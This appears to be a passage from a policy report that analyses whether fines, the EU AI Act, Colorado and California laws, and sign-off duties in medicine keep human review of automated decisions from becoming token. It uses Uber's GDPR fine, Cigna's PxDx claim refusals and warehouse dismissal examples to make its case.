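The last row covers permanent deactivation for fraud, for which Uber had two reviewers. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already called their work symbolic. The French regulator describes the fine as a penalty for decisions with a "complete absence of human intervention", so the largest penalty for breaking Article 22 seems not to cover these deactivations.

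Uber's figure of 126 covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out every suspension for suspected fraud. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, notes that the authority has not published its own figure. Without one, the public cannot fully judge whether the fine is proportionate. If 126 drivers had lost their accounts in each of the five years, the fine would be about €1.3 million per driver. If there were tens of thousands of temporary suspensions, it would be a small fraction of that per suspension.

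The GDPR caps the fine at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion. By Rijo's calculation, the authority asked for 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the maximum. It used the 2025 turnover although the conduct had ended by 2022, so a company that grows quickly can expect a larger fine than its size at the time of the violation would suggest.

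Uber has appealed. When the Board summarised the case on 8 October 2026, no court had given a final decision.

### Would a fine like this stop anyone?

A company deciding whether to pay for reviewers would compare the fine with what it could save. Suppose a platform suspends 100,000 drivers a year, and a proper review of each suspension takes an hour at €40. Leaving the decisions to software would save it €20 million in wages over five years. If it expected to pay €825 million if caught, a 2.4% chance of being caught in that time would cancel the saving.

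However, the company would not expect to pay the whole sum immediately. The Dutch authority imposed its fine about six years after the midpoint of the period the fine covered. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, €825 million in six years is worth about €466 million today. Sterling also notes that European courts often reduce or reverse large fines after years of appeals.

| What the company expects to pay | Value today | Chance of being caught that cancels a €20 million saving |
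|---|---|---|
| €825 million immediately | €825 million | 2.4% |
| €825 million after six years | €466 million | 4.3% |
| Half of that, after an appeal | €233 million | 8.6% |
| A tenth of that, after an appeal | €47 million | 43% |

Uber's fine can still deter despite the delay, though the regulator must be roughly twice as likely to detect a violation. A deep cut on appeal would raise the required chance of detection to a level few regulators could reach, so the final size of the fine matters more than the delay.

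These calculations leave out some things that a manager would consider. Reviewing each suspension takes time, during which a dishonest driver can keep overcharging passengers, so acting at once saves the platform more than wages. The €825 million also overstates the penalty for automation alone, because part of it was for poor information, and the authority's published summary does not divide the amount between the two violations. The managers who chose automation in 2018 may also have left long before the fine, and a chief executive who expects to stay for four years has less to fear from a fine in eight years than the company's shareholders do.

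Some evidence suggests that enforcement changed what Uber did. The company had stopped the practices before it was fined, and IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports its statement that it gave them up years ago. It could have done so because of the drivers' complaint, the investigation, the Amsterdam rulings or bad publicity, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered. The published findings also don't compare Uber with its rivals, so they don't show whether competing platforms kept reviewers and lost business to Uber, as the theory of a race to full autonomy would predict.

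Private claims could add to the cost. The foundation WIE International has started a collective action in the Netherlands on behalf of anyone who has driven for Uber since December 2020 in any of seven countries, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, claims that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates trips. Economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch sample came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. For every 10,000 drivers like those in the sample, that would be about €36 million a year.

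These are the claimant's figures, and no court has tested them. If the foundation wins, damages over several years could rival the fine. The judges would also have to decide whether many small decisions together affect a driver seriously enough for the ban to apply. The foundation argues that none of the exceptions applies to Uber. If the court agrees, Uber could not comply by hiring reviewers, because no workforce could approve every fare in time. It might have to return to a simpler tariff that people set in advance.

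### The harder case to prove

This was the easiest kind of violation for the authority to prove, because when no employee takes part in a decision, the company has no reviewer's name, note or time of review to show an inspector. If Uber had paid someone to approve each suspension, the inspector would have had to prove that the approvals were only a formality.

Regulators do not appear to have fined any company for token review alone. The Amsterdam case came closest, but the court imposed its penalty for withholding information. A company reading these cases together might conclude that the danger lies in having no reviewer, and that a cheap reviewer is good protection, as it was in the first worked example.

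IO+ suggests that Uber's appeal may clarify when software is flagging a case for a person and when its recommendation is in effect the decision. But if the judges accept that nobody reviewed the suspensions, they will not need to say how good a review must be. They would reach that question only if Uber proved that its employees had taken part.

A better opportunity to test the ban may come in 2027, when the European Data Protection Board plans an enforcement action on recruitment. Recruitment is a good test because rejecting an applicant can have serious effects, many employers receive more applications than their staff can read, and the regulators' guidelines accept that software may sometimes sift them. Inspectors could ask an employer which exception it relies on and whether it has evidence that reading the applications was impractical. If the employer claims that a recruiter makes the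 decisions, they could ask how long the recruiter spent on each rejected application and how many applicants she advanced after the software had ranked them low.

Such questions would catch obvious cases of token review, such as a recruiter who rejected 3,000 people in an afternoon and cannot have considered all the relevant data about each. For less obvious cases, inspectors would need to test recruiters with planted files, as described earlier. A first fine based on such evidence, if upheld on appeal, would do more to discourage token review than another large fine for having no reviewer.

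Even then, researchers would need to measure how companies behave before anyone could say that the ban deters. They would have to record the minutes reviewers spend on each file and the share of planted errors they catch, because a simple count of reviewers would make a company that added a token one look like a success. Ideally, they would measure the same companies before and after the 2027 inspections, along with similar uninspected companies. British firms could serve as a further comparison, since the United Kingdom replaced its version of the ban in February 2026. If reviewers at the inspected companies caught more errors and those companies kept their customers, the ban would be working as a common minimum. It would be producing only the appearance of review if the companies hired more reviewers without catching more errors.

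## Whether a law can require real review: the EU AI Act, Colorado and California

An inspector who suspects token review under Article 22 has to show that a reviewer gave a case no real thought, and the company holds nearly all the evidence. Lawmakers have tried to avoid this problem in different ways. The EU's AI Act regulates how a provider builds a system and who supervises it. Colorado presumes that a score influenced the person who saw it unless the organisation can prove otherwise. California will require employers to find other evidence before dismissing someone mainly on a software recommendation.

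Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing any packer who averages fewer than 90 items an hour for three weeks. One packer handles 3,400 items in each 40-hour week, or 85 an hour, so the software flags her. But the conveyor belt at her station was stopped for six hours each week, and she packed 100 items an hour in the 34 hours it ran. The maintenance department's log records the stoppages, but the software does not read that log.

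A supervisor cannot find this mistake by looking only at the score, however carefully, but could find it in minutes by opening the log or talking to the packer.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about design. The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

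Article 14 does not require a person to review each decision, so an overseer who could have reversed a dismissal but never looked at it may comply with its text just as fully as one who read the whole file.

The provision on automation bias is weaker than it sounds. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning and a page in the manual are enough to keep overseers aware of the problem. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals warned about a biased system followed it as readily as others followed a fair one. Automation bias also depends on how many cases an overseer handles and how her manager treats her when she disagrees with the system, and the provider controls neither.

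Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the warehouse, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it starts using such a system. The article does not mention giving overseers time, although "support" could include it. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff, so assigning one trained supervisor to 2,500 packers would break no explicit rule.

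A provider could limit the workload in its instructions. If the manual limited each person to 30 dismissal recommendations a day, the warehouse would have to comply. But a provider whose manual calls for three supervisors will lose sales to a competitor whose manual calls for only one. Providers can therefore race to write lighter instructions, and deployers can follow them fully while human review shrinks.

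A technical standard could put vendors on an equal footing. If a provider follows a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that its system meets the Act's design requirements. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten topics, including human oversight. They missed the April 2025 deadline, and the Commission later cited the lack of standards as one reason for postponing the duty. The Commission also missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The standards will not settle reviewers' workload, because the presumption covers the provider's design and not the deployer's staffing under Article 26.

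The warehouse's software would be high-risk, since the Act lists systems that evaluate workers' performance or help decide whom to dismiss. Once the duties apply, the vendor would have to explain the limits of the score, and a trained supervisor would have the authority to ignore it. Both could comply fully with Articles 14 and 26 and the packer could still lose her job, because neither article requires the supervisor to open the maintenance log. Another article would let her ask her employer to explain what part the system played, and she might then work out what went wrong.

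### The two-person check

Article 14 of the Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on any match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much this helps depends on whether the two people work separately. Suppose each would wrongly accept a false match 30% of the time. If they judge independently, both accept it 9% of the time. If the second sees the first's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 30% and the second check adds no protection. The Act's preamble says it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two checks automatically. If those logs repeatedly showed the second confirmation two seconds after the first, that would suggest a token check.

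EU or national law can waive the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of these systems, and they may arrest or turn away a person they misidentify. The Act's strictest review rule could therefore vary by country in the areas where mistakes are most serious.

### Software that only prepares a decision

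Article 6(3) lets a provider avoid all the high-risk duties. Even in a sensitive field such as employment, a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, it must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare for an assessment.

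The Act exempts software that looks for departures from a pattern of decisions, provided it does not replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review. For example, a supervisor might decide to dismiss a packer, and the software might then flag that the supervisor had kept others with similar records. This order resembles the remedy of having reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's output.

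The warehouse's vendor cannot use the exemption, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work. A program that ranks job applicants is excluded for the same reason, but one that puts CVs into a standard format may qualify.

Providers assess for themselves whether they are exempt. They have to document the assessment before they sell the system and give it to authorities on request, but at that point they don't know how customers will use the system. If a busy recruiter rejects applicants after reading only a "preparatory" summary, the software has had a large influence on the decision, and the provider's file won't show this.

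### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law uses nearly the same phrase, but applies it to what happened in each decision. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced a 2024 law that never took effect, covers decisions about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. Software "materially influences" such a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking someone.

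A deployer that uses software in this way must give notice beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain within 30 days what part the software played. The person can then have factual errors corrected and ask for "meaningful human review".

Unlike the policies Green studied, Colorado's statute defines what makes a review meaningful. The deployer must designate a trained reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". She also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, where it is unreliable, and the main factors that produced it. In the warehouse, the maintenance log would be primary evidence, so reading only the score would not meet the definition.

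However, the deployer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". That is an awkward limit for a common minimum, because what is commercially reasonable may depend on what competitors do. If hardly any warehouses offer proper reviews, one that doesn't can argue that the cost of providing them would put it at an unreasonable disadvantage.

The state's Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the passages on hiring. The rules presume that a rank, score, classification or recommendation that software produces about a person materially influenced the employer's decision if the employer reviewed it before or while making the decision.

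The employer can rebut this by showing that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information besides the software's output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise to reach her own view. It can also show that she decided against the software's output.

In one example in the rules, a manager reads work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees their scores. The presumption applies to him, but he can probably rebut it if he has evidence of his review. If he had hired the top-ranked candidate without that review, he would have no evidence to rebut it. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips, which advises employers that "a human made the final call" is not enough by itself.

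The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach when it asked what Uber's employees had actually done in the drivers' cases. Those drivers had to sue first, whereas employers in Colorado know in advance that they will need the evidence. Few seem to have it. Staney has worked in recruitment for 20 years and cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they decided on a candidate, although companies did record how fast recruiters worked.

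### What an employer gains by proving its review

If an employer rebuts the presumption, the law's duties do not apply to that decision. Otherwise, using the software still does not break the law, but the employer owes the applicant notice, an explanation and a chance of review afterwards. Colorado therefore does not require anyone to review a decision before it takes effect.

Suppose an employer rejects 1,000 applicants. Independent reviews of 12 minutes each, at $40 an hour, would cost it $8,000. If it lets the score decide instead, it might spend $1,000 on explanatory letters and $800 on hour-long reviews for the 20 applicants who ask. Under these assumptions, it saves $6,200 by dropping advance review and disclosing that it has done so. Some employers will dislike telling a thousand people that software rejected them, and may pay for reviews to avoid it. But the law mainly discourages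 employers from pretending to review applications, and puts much less pressure on them to actually review them. An employer that openly drops its reviewers still gains an advantage over rivals that keep theirs.

The later review has some strict requirements. According to Staney, an employer has ten days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review, and AI "may not assist" in it. The ban on AI stops an employer from having one program approve another's work. It may also make reviews somewhat less accurate, since the law students who checked debt cases did better with an AI system's help.

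Staney writes about hiring, but the statute also protects employees and covers decisions that terminate an opportunity. If the warehouse were in Colorado, the packer might wait 30 days for an explanation and another 45 for the result of her review. She would then have gone nearly 11 weeks without wages, and nobody would have had to check the maintenance log until the review began.

Enforcement is limited too. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, the law gives applicants no new right to sue, and employers have 60 days to cure a violation. If an employer can run token reviews until it receives a notice and then fix them, it has little to fear from being caught the first time. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the adopted rules are not yet final. In April, a court put enforcement on hold while it considers a challenge from the AI company xAI. xAI was then suing over the 2024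 law, and National Law Review expects the new statute to make many of the company's claims moot.

### Two opposite complaints

The presumption changed considerably before it was adopted. The Colorado Department of Law opened the formal process in August with its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked for views on what should count as material influence. According to the employment law firm Ogletree, one option in that draft let an employer rebut the presumption with a judgment the decision-maker had recorded before seeing the score. A computer can timestamp both events, so that evidence would have been harder to invent afterwards than a statement that someone had thought independently.

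The October draft presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the output was about the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this "penalizes accuracy". A trained reviewer who studied the evidence and honestly reached the same answer as the software would trigger the presumption, and Crenshaw argued that employers would then have less reason to pay for human review.

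This is partly right. A rule triggered by agreement would treat the careful and passive clerks in the earlier lender comparison the same way. But the presumption only requires the employer to produce its records, which a careful reviewer should have, and does not find anyone at fault.

The adopted text, as Staney quotes it, applies if the employer saw the score, and no longer depends on whether the decision matched it. This answers the Chamber's objection to the trigger but also covers employers who disagreed with the software. Disagreement still counts as evidence in their favour, so a cynical employer could tell its recruiters to depart from the ranking now and then, like the clerk who changed every fiftieth file. This would gain the employer little if the evidence counts only for the decision in question, but it would be an easy way to hide reliance on the software if investigators treat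 occasional disagreement as a sign of general independence.

The Chamber also asked the Department to exclude tools that apply criteria people set in advance, such as a fixed cut-off, and this request would have mattered more to the packer. The warehouse could then say that a manager had chosen the 90 items an hour and that the software only did the division. But the error was in the division, because the software counted hours when the belt was not moving.

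The Chamber also wanted looser rules for the review after a decision. Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override. That description omits the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the system's output, the two conditions a token reviewer is most likely to fail.

Other industry groups objected to the threshold itself. CTA, which represents technology companies, asked Colorado to exempt any tool if a person with the authority to override its output independently reviews that output. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications firms, preferred California's privacy rules, which cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

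Consumer groups complained of the opposite problem. EPIC (2026), a privacy research centre in Washington, applauded the Department in July for using its power to write rules. By late October EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay still called the draft a positive step, but warned that deployers could use some of its provisions to evade responsibility. Any rebuttable presumption gives grounds for that worry, because an employer first decides privately whether it could rebut the presumption. If it thinks it could, it sends no explanation, and the applicant may never learn that there was a score to ask about.

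### How California's privacy rules reward a reviewer

California's privacy regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, make this weakness worse. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's law. The regulations do not cover a system if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use its output, reviews and analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

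The test is demanding on paper, since a reviewer who never looked beyond the score would fail it if other relevant information existed. But a business that can claim its reviewer passes does not have to notify people before using covered technology, tell them afterwards how the software reached its output, or offer them a way to opt out or appeal to a human. California's regulations also lack Colorado's presumption that a score mattered, so a regulator starts with the business's own description of what its reviewer does.

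Suppose the warehouse is in California. It trains a supervisor to read productivity scores, gives her written authority to overrule them, and tells her to consider any other relevant information. It then sends her 60 recommendations a day. If the business treats the system as outside the regulations because a human reviews its recommendations, the packer receives no privacy notice. The packer is the only person involved who knows about the broken belt, so she is best placed to expose a token review, but she may not know that software scored her or that there was a review to complain about.

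The regulations also leave out smaller businesses. A company has to comply only if it has annual revenue of about $28 million or more, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no size threshold and also covers non-profit organisations, so it comes closer to binding all competitors.

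### California's demand for other evidence

SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Allwork.Space, and will limit what the Californian warehouse can do even if its supervisor passes the privacy test. International Business Times' *California Employers Will no Longer be Able to Fire People Just* (2026), published after the governor signed the bill, reports that besides the ban on relying on software alone, an employer must support the decision with other evidence if software is the main factor. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) adds that an employer relying primarily on software must also have a person review the case, notify the worker and give her access to data.

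An earlier version of the bill required a human reviewer to conduct an independent investigation and compile "corroborating or supporting information", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. That could include managers' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's output, peer reviews and witness interviews. The California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) announced the final vote with the looser phrase "human oversight and verification", so the duty to investigate may have become lighter by then.

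This approach suits the packer better than the others do. The supervisor has to look beyond the score before the dismissal, and the packer or someone at the next station would probably mention the belt if interviewed.

Checking dismissals is also fairly cheap, because employers dismiss far fewer people than they score. At two hours per investigation and $40 an hour, checking the roughly 300 dismissals at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse would have cost about $24,000, or less than $10 for each full-time worker there. A rival that skipped the checks would gain very little, so a race to drop this kind of review should be easier to stop than a race to drop review of loan applications.

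The $500 penalty in the earlier version might still be too low to deter employers unless the state often caught violators. Workers could help expose violations because, in the version Mondaq describes, an employer relying primarily on software had to send them a separate written notice. The notice had to name the product, the data and output used, and the corroborating evidence the reviewer had gathered. If it mentioned an interview with a colleague, the worker could ask the colleague whether the interview took place.

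### When the other evidence is not independent

An employer can satisfy a corroboration rule with evidence that comes from the same software. The packer's personnel file may contain two warnings for low productivity that the system generated in the earlier weeks. Her manager's evaluation may call her slow because the manager reads the same dashboard. The file would then hold four pieces of evidence against her, all resting on the assumption that the belt was running.

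Suppose the software flags 100 workers, of whom 80 are slow and 20 are not. Their managers have watched them work, and agree with the flag for 90% of the slow workers and 20% of the others. If the employer dismisses only those whose managers agree, it dismisses 72 slow workers and four others, so about 5% of the dismissals are wrong. If the managers copy the score instead, it dismisses all 100, and 20% of the dismissals are wrong. Every file contains a manager's opinion in both cases, so an inspector who only counted the documents would not see the difference.

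The earlier version's wording had another weakness. It told the reviewer to compile support for a decision, so she could stop as soon as she found some. The maintenance log does not support the packer's dismissal, so a supervisor who followed that instruction narrowly would have no reason to open it. Legislators could instead tell the reviewer to look for facts that would show the score is wrong, and to record where she looked.

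An employer may also deny that it relied *primarily* on software by saying that the score was one of several things the supervisor considered. Under SB 947, the worker or the state might then have to prove otherwise. A presumption like Colorado's would help. If California presumed that the score was the primary reason for any dismissal the software had recommended, the employer would have to produce its other reasons or its corroboration.

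### Which records are hardest to fake

Each law leaves a token reviewer with different papers to show an inspector.

| Law | Must anyone examine the packer's case before she is dismissed? | What a token reviewer could show | What might expose her |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | A training certificate and an override button | Logs showing that she never opened the case |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No, though the employer escapes other duties if it can prove an independent review | A note that she considered other information | Records of when she opened that information, and for how long |
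| California privacy rules | No, though a qualifying review takes the system out of scope | A written procedure and a job description | The same records, if a regulator asks for them |
| California SB 947 | Yes, if software is the main reason | Old warnings that the same software produced | The author, date and original source of each piece of evidence |

Independent evidence is the hardest of these to fake. The employer writes the training certificate, the procedure and the note about what a supervisor considered, and it can produce all of them in bulk. The maintenance department kept its log for its own purposes, before anyone thought of dismissing the packer. To make the log match the score, the warehouse would have to alter a record that mechanics also use, or persuade colleagues to lie. Some employers might do that once, but doing it 300 times a year would be difficult and risky.

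The laws in the table would work better together. A combined rule would presume that the score was the main reason for the dismissal, and the employer could rebut this only with evidence that was neither an output of the software nor an input to it. The employer would have to record each document's source and date, when the supervisor opened it, and what the worker said when asked. Colorado already requires deployers to keep records of their compliance for three years. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a dismissed worker may need longer than that to find a lawyer.

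Inspectors could also plant errors that are invisible in the score. They might give a supervisor ten recommendations for invented workers whose low scores came from stopped belts, and record the stoppages in a test copy of the maintenance log. She should catch nearly all of them if she opens the log, but extra effort on the day of the inspection won't help if she looks only at the score.

Real review depends on having another source of evidence. In a warehouse, a reviewer can ask mechanics, supervisors and people at the next station. A delivery driver works alone, and the app that scores her may also hold the only record of her routes, waiting times and customers' complaints. If the app wrongly records a closed road as a detour, her employer may have only her account to check it against.

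## Whether personal liability keeps review real: sign-off in medicine and law

A supervisor who approves an automated decision to dismiss a packer risks little herself if the decision is wrong, whereas a doctor or lawyer can lose money or her licence to practise over what she signs. Sign-off rules rely on that threat. If the threat works, lawmakers don't have to list the records a reviewer must open, because she has her own reasons to open them.

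### Refusing care in California

SB 1120, the California law on health insurers that took effect in January 2025, allows only clinicians to issue refusals. This rule predates SB 1120; an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it as existing law.

The new law changed how the clinician must decide. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A competent clinician must make that judgment by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable", and the individual circumstances. The requirement covers both requests made in advance and claims for treatment already given. The insurer must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible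 for a refusal, so the doctor can call and ask what that person read.

The state regulator can fine a health plan for each failure, and a wilful violation by the plan is a crime, but the law sets no penalty for the doctor who signs. The medical board still oversees her licence. The law also doesn't set a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of refusals per doctor. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have since passed similar laws.

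### What Cigna's doctors signed

In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software compared each procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that were not on Cigna's list. Medical directors then signed the refusals in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

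Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims because a nurse and a doctor had to review a claim before the company could refuse it. That review could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the tests. The duty to involve a doctor therefore protected patients by making refusals expensive, whether or not the doctors were good at spotting mistakes. PxDx removed that protection, although doctors still signed the refusals. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, so proper reviews would have cost more than they saved.

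Alan Muney, the doctor who led the work at Cigna, said his team had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, and insurance executives said that such systems existed throughout the industry. Their spread is consistent with a race to full autonomy but does not show that competition drove it, because the savings would have tempted even an insurer with no rivals.

Cigna disputes the account. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their cases, it says the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate. The company says its directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal.

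The number of refusals, however, also limits how long a director could have spent on each claim. ProPublica found from Cigna's monthly scorecards for its directors that one had refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If the director worked 320 hours in that time and did nothing else, each claim got about 9.5 seconds on average. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about these numbers.

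Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Under their health plans, a medical director was to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its directors did so by using its PxDx algorithm. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading of the plans, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He was ruling on whether the patients had stated a valid claim, and had not yet weighed evidence of what the doctors did.

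Cigna won on other points. The judge dismissed the patients' main claim, which sought the benefits themselves, because the patients could not identify terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that three plaintiffs dropped out because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their claims.

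By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed to finish written arguments by March 2027 on whether the case can cover other patients. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027, more than five years after the refusals on the scorecards. This case and a parallel one in Connecticut name Cigna companies as defendants, but none of the doctors who signed.

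If ProPublica's account is right, the same practice would now break SB 1120, because a doctor cannot consider a patient's history without opening the file. It is less clear whether the practice would break the law if Cigna's account is right. An insurer might argue that a routine blood test needs no clinical history beyond the diagnosis code, and that the words "as applicable" allow a review without it.

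### Medicare pays for savings

On 1 January 2026 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, began its own trial of AI-assisted review. Under the WISeR model, six companies check requests for selected treatments in six states (Georgetown CHIR, *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*). Providers can instead treat the patient first and face a review before Medicare pays (Ensemble Health Partners, *The WISeR Model*). Either way the AI speeds up the work, but a licensed clinician must review any refusal before the company issues it.

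The companies earn a percentage of the money they save Medicare. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the agency believes this will not encourage refusals, because it will monitor them and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the trial.

A clinician who signs off on refusals still costs her employer money when she reverses one. Suppose the company keeps 10% of the savings, so it earns $500 when its refusal of a $5,000 treatment stands. If she spends 12 minutes on the file and reverses the refusal, the company loses that $500 and pays about $30 for her time, at $150 an hour. She may be conscientious and do it anyway, but the company decides how many files she gets, which limits the time she can spend on each.

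Early reports on the trial are mostly about delay. In April, the Office of Sen. Cantwell published figures from the University of Washington's medical system. Under WISeR, approvals took 15 to 20 days, up from one day for urgent requests and three days for standard ones. The figures cover one hospital system, and a critic of the programme chose to publish them. EFF, a digital rights group, sued and obtained about 1,000 pages of Medicare's records, which it says show widespread delays and refusals and include reports of harm to patients.

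A rule that only a clinician may refuse care doesn't stop insurers from leaving requests undecided, because nobody has to sign off on a delay. California's law addresses this by barring software from delaying care on medical grounds and giving insurers five business days to decide most requests once they have the information they need.

In a June letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) complained that Medicare had not released comprehensive data on the trial. Without such data, outsiders cannot tell how long the clinicians spend on each refusal or how often they overrule the software.

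### Doctors who check a diagnosis

A doctor who reads a scan has more to fear than an insurer's medical director, because a missed cancer can lead to a malpractice suit. Yet doctors show strong automation bias in experiments. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 45.5%.

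Training does not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI to diagnose six written cases with a language model's advice. Half the doctors saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, against 85% for those who saw sound advice.

Nobody could sue the doctors in these experiments, so they might be more careful with real patients. But fear of a lawsuit can also make a doctor defer to the software. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, mock jurors more often sided against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who overrules an alarm therefore takes an extra legal risk. If she agrees with a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary test but is unlikely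 to sue.

California's bill AB 2575 is meant to address the opposite pressure, from hospitals that blame staff for departing from the software. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the bill would protect clinicians' freedom to override the software. It would also stop developers and hospitals from using a clinician's choice as a defence when a patient sues over the software's output. That would make it harder to turn the clinician into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

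Another bill, AB 1979, became law on 30 September 2026. The California Nurses Association sponsored it, and the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) took a neutral position. The strict April version, in the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), required clinics to ensure that staff did not base specified clinical decisions solely on the software's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when approving those decisions.

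The final text is weaker, requiring a clinic only to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise such judgment (reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, 2026). A doctor who approves every recommendation without reading it still has that ability, so this part of the law resembles the AI Act's duty to provide an override button.

A second, firmer part of the law bars health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to perform independently any clinical function that only a licensed person may legally perform, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing it. No medical provider in the state can therefore undercut the others by replacing its clinicians altogether. The medical boards can discipline doctors who break the rules, and licensing boards can seek injunctions when a violation amounts to unlicensed practice.

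### Where software needs no signature

Regulators have sometimes deliberately removed the need for a doctor's approval. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. Its makers had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

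Suppose 1,000 patients take the test and 200 of them have the disease. The software refers 174 of these to a specialist and misses 26. It also refers 72 healthy people. The specialist will correct the 72 false alarms, but no doctor checks the 26 missed patients, who may not learn of the mistake until their next screening or until their sight gets worse.

The regulator could accept this risk because the trial had measured it beforehand, much as Green would require of government agencies. The maker also agreed to take responsibility for the device's performance and bought malpractice insurance. Liability therefore moved from the doctor who would have signed off to a company that can reduce errors for every patient by improving the software.

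In January 2026, Utah began a bolder trial that let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, excluding often-abused drugs such as opioids. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could renew prescriptions in that class on its own. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal and, like the maker of IDx-DR, held malpractice insurance for its AI.

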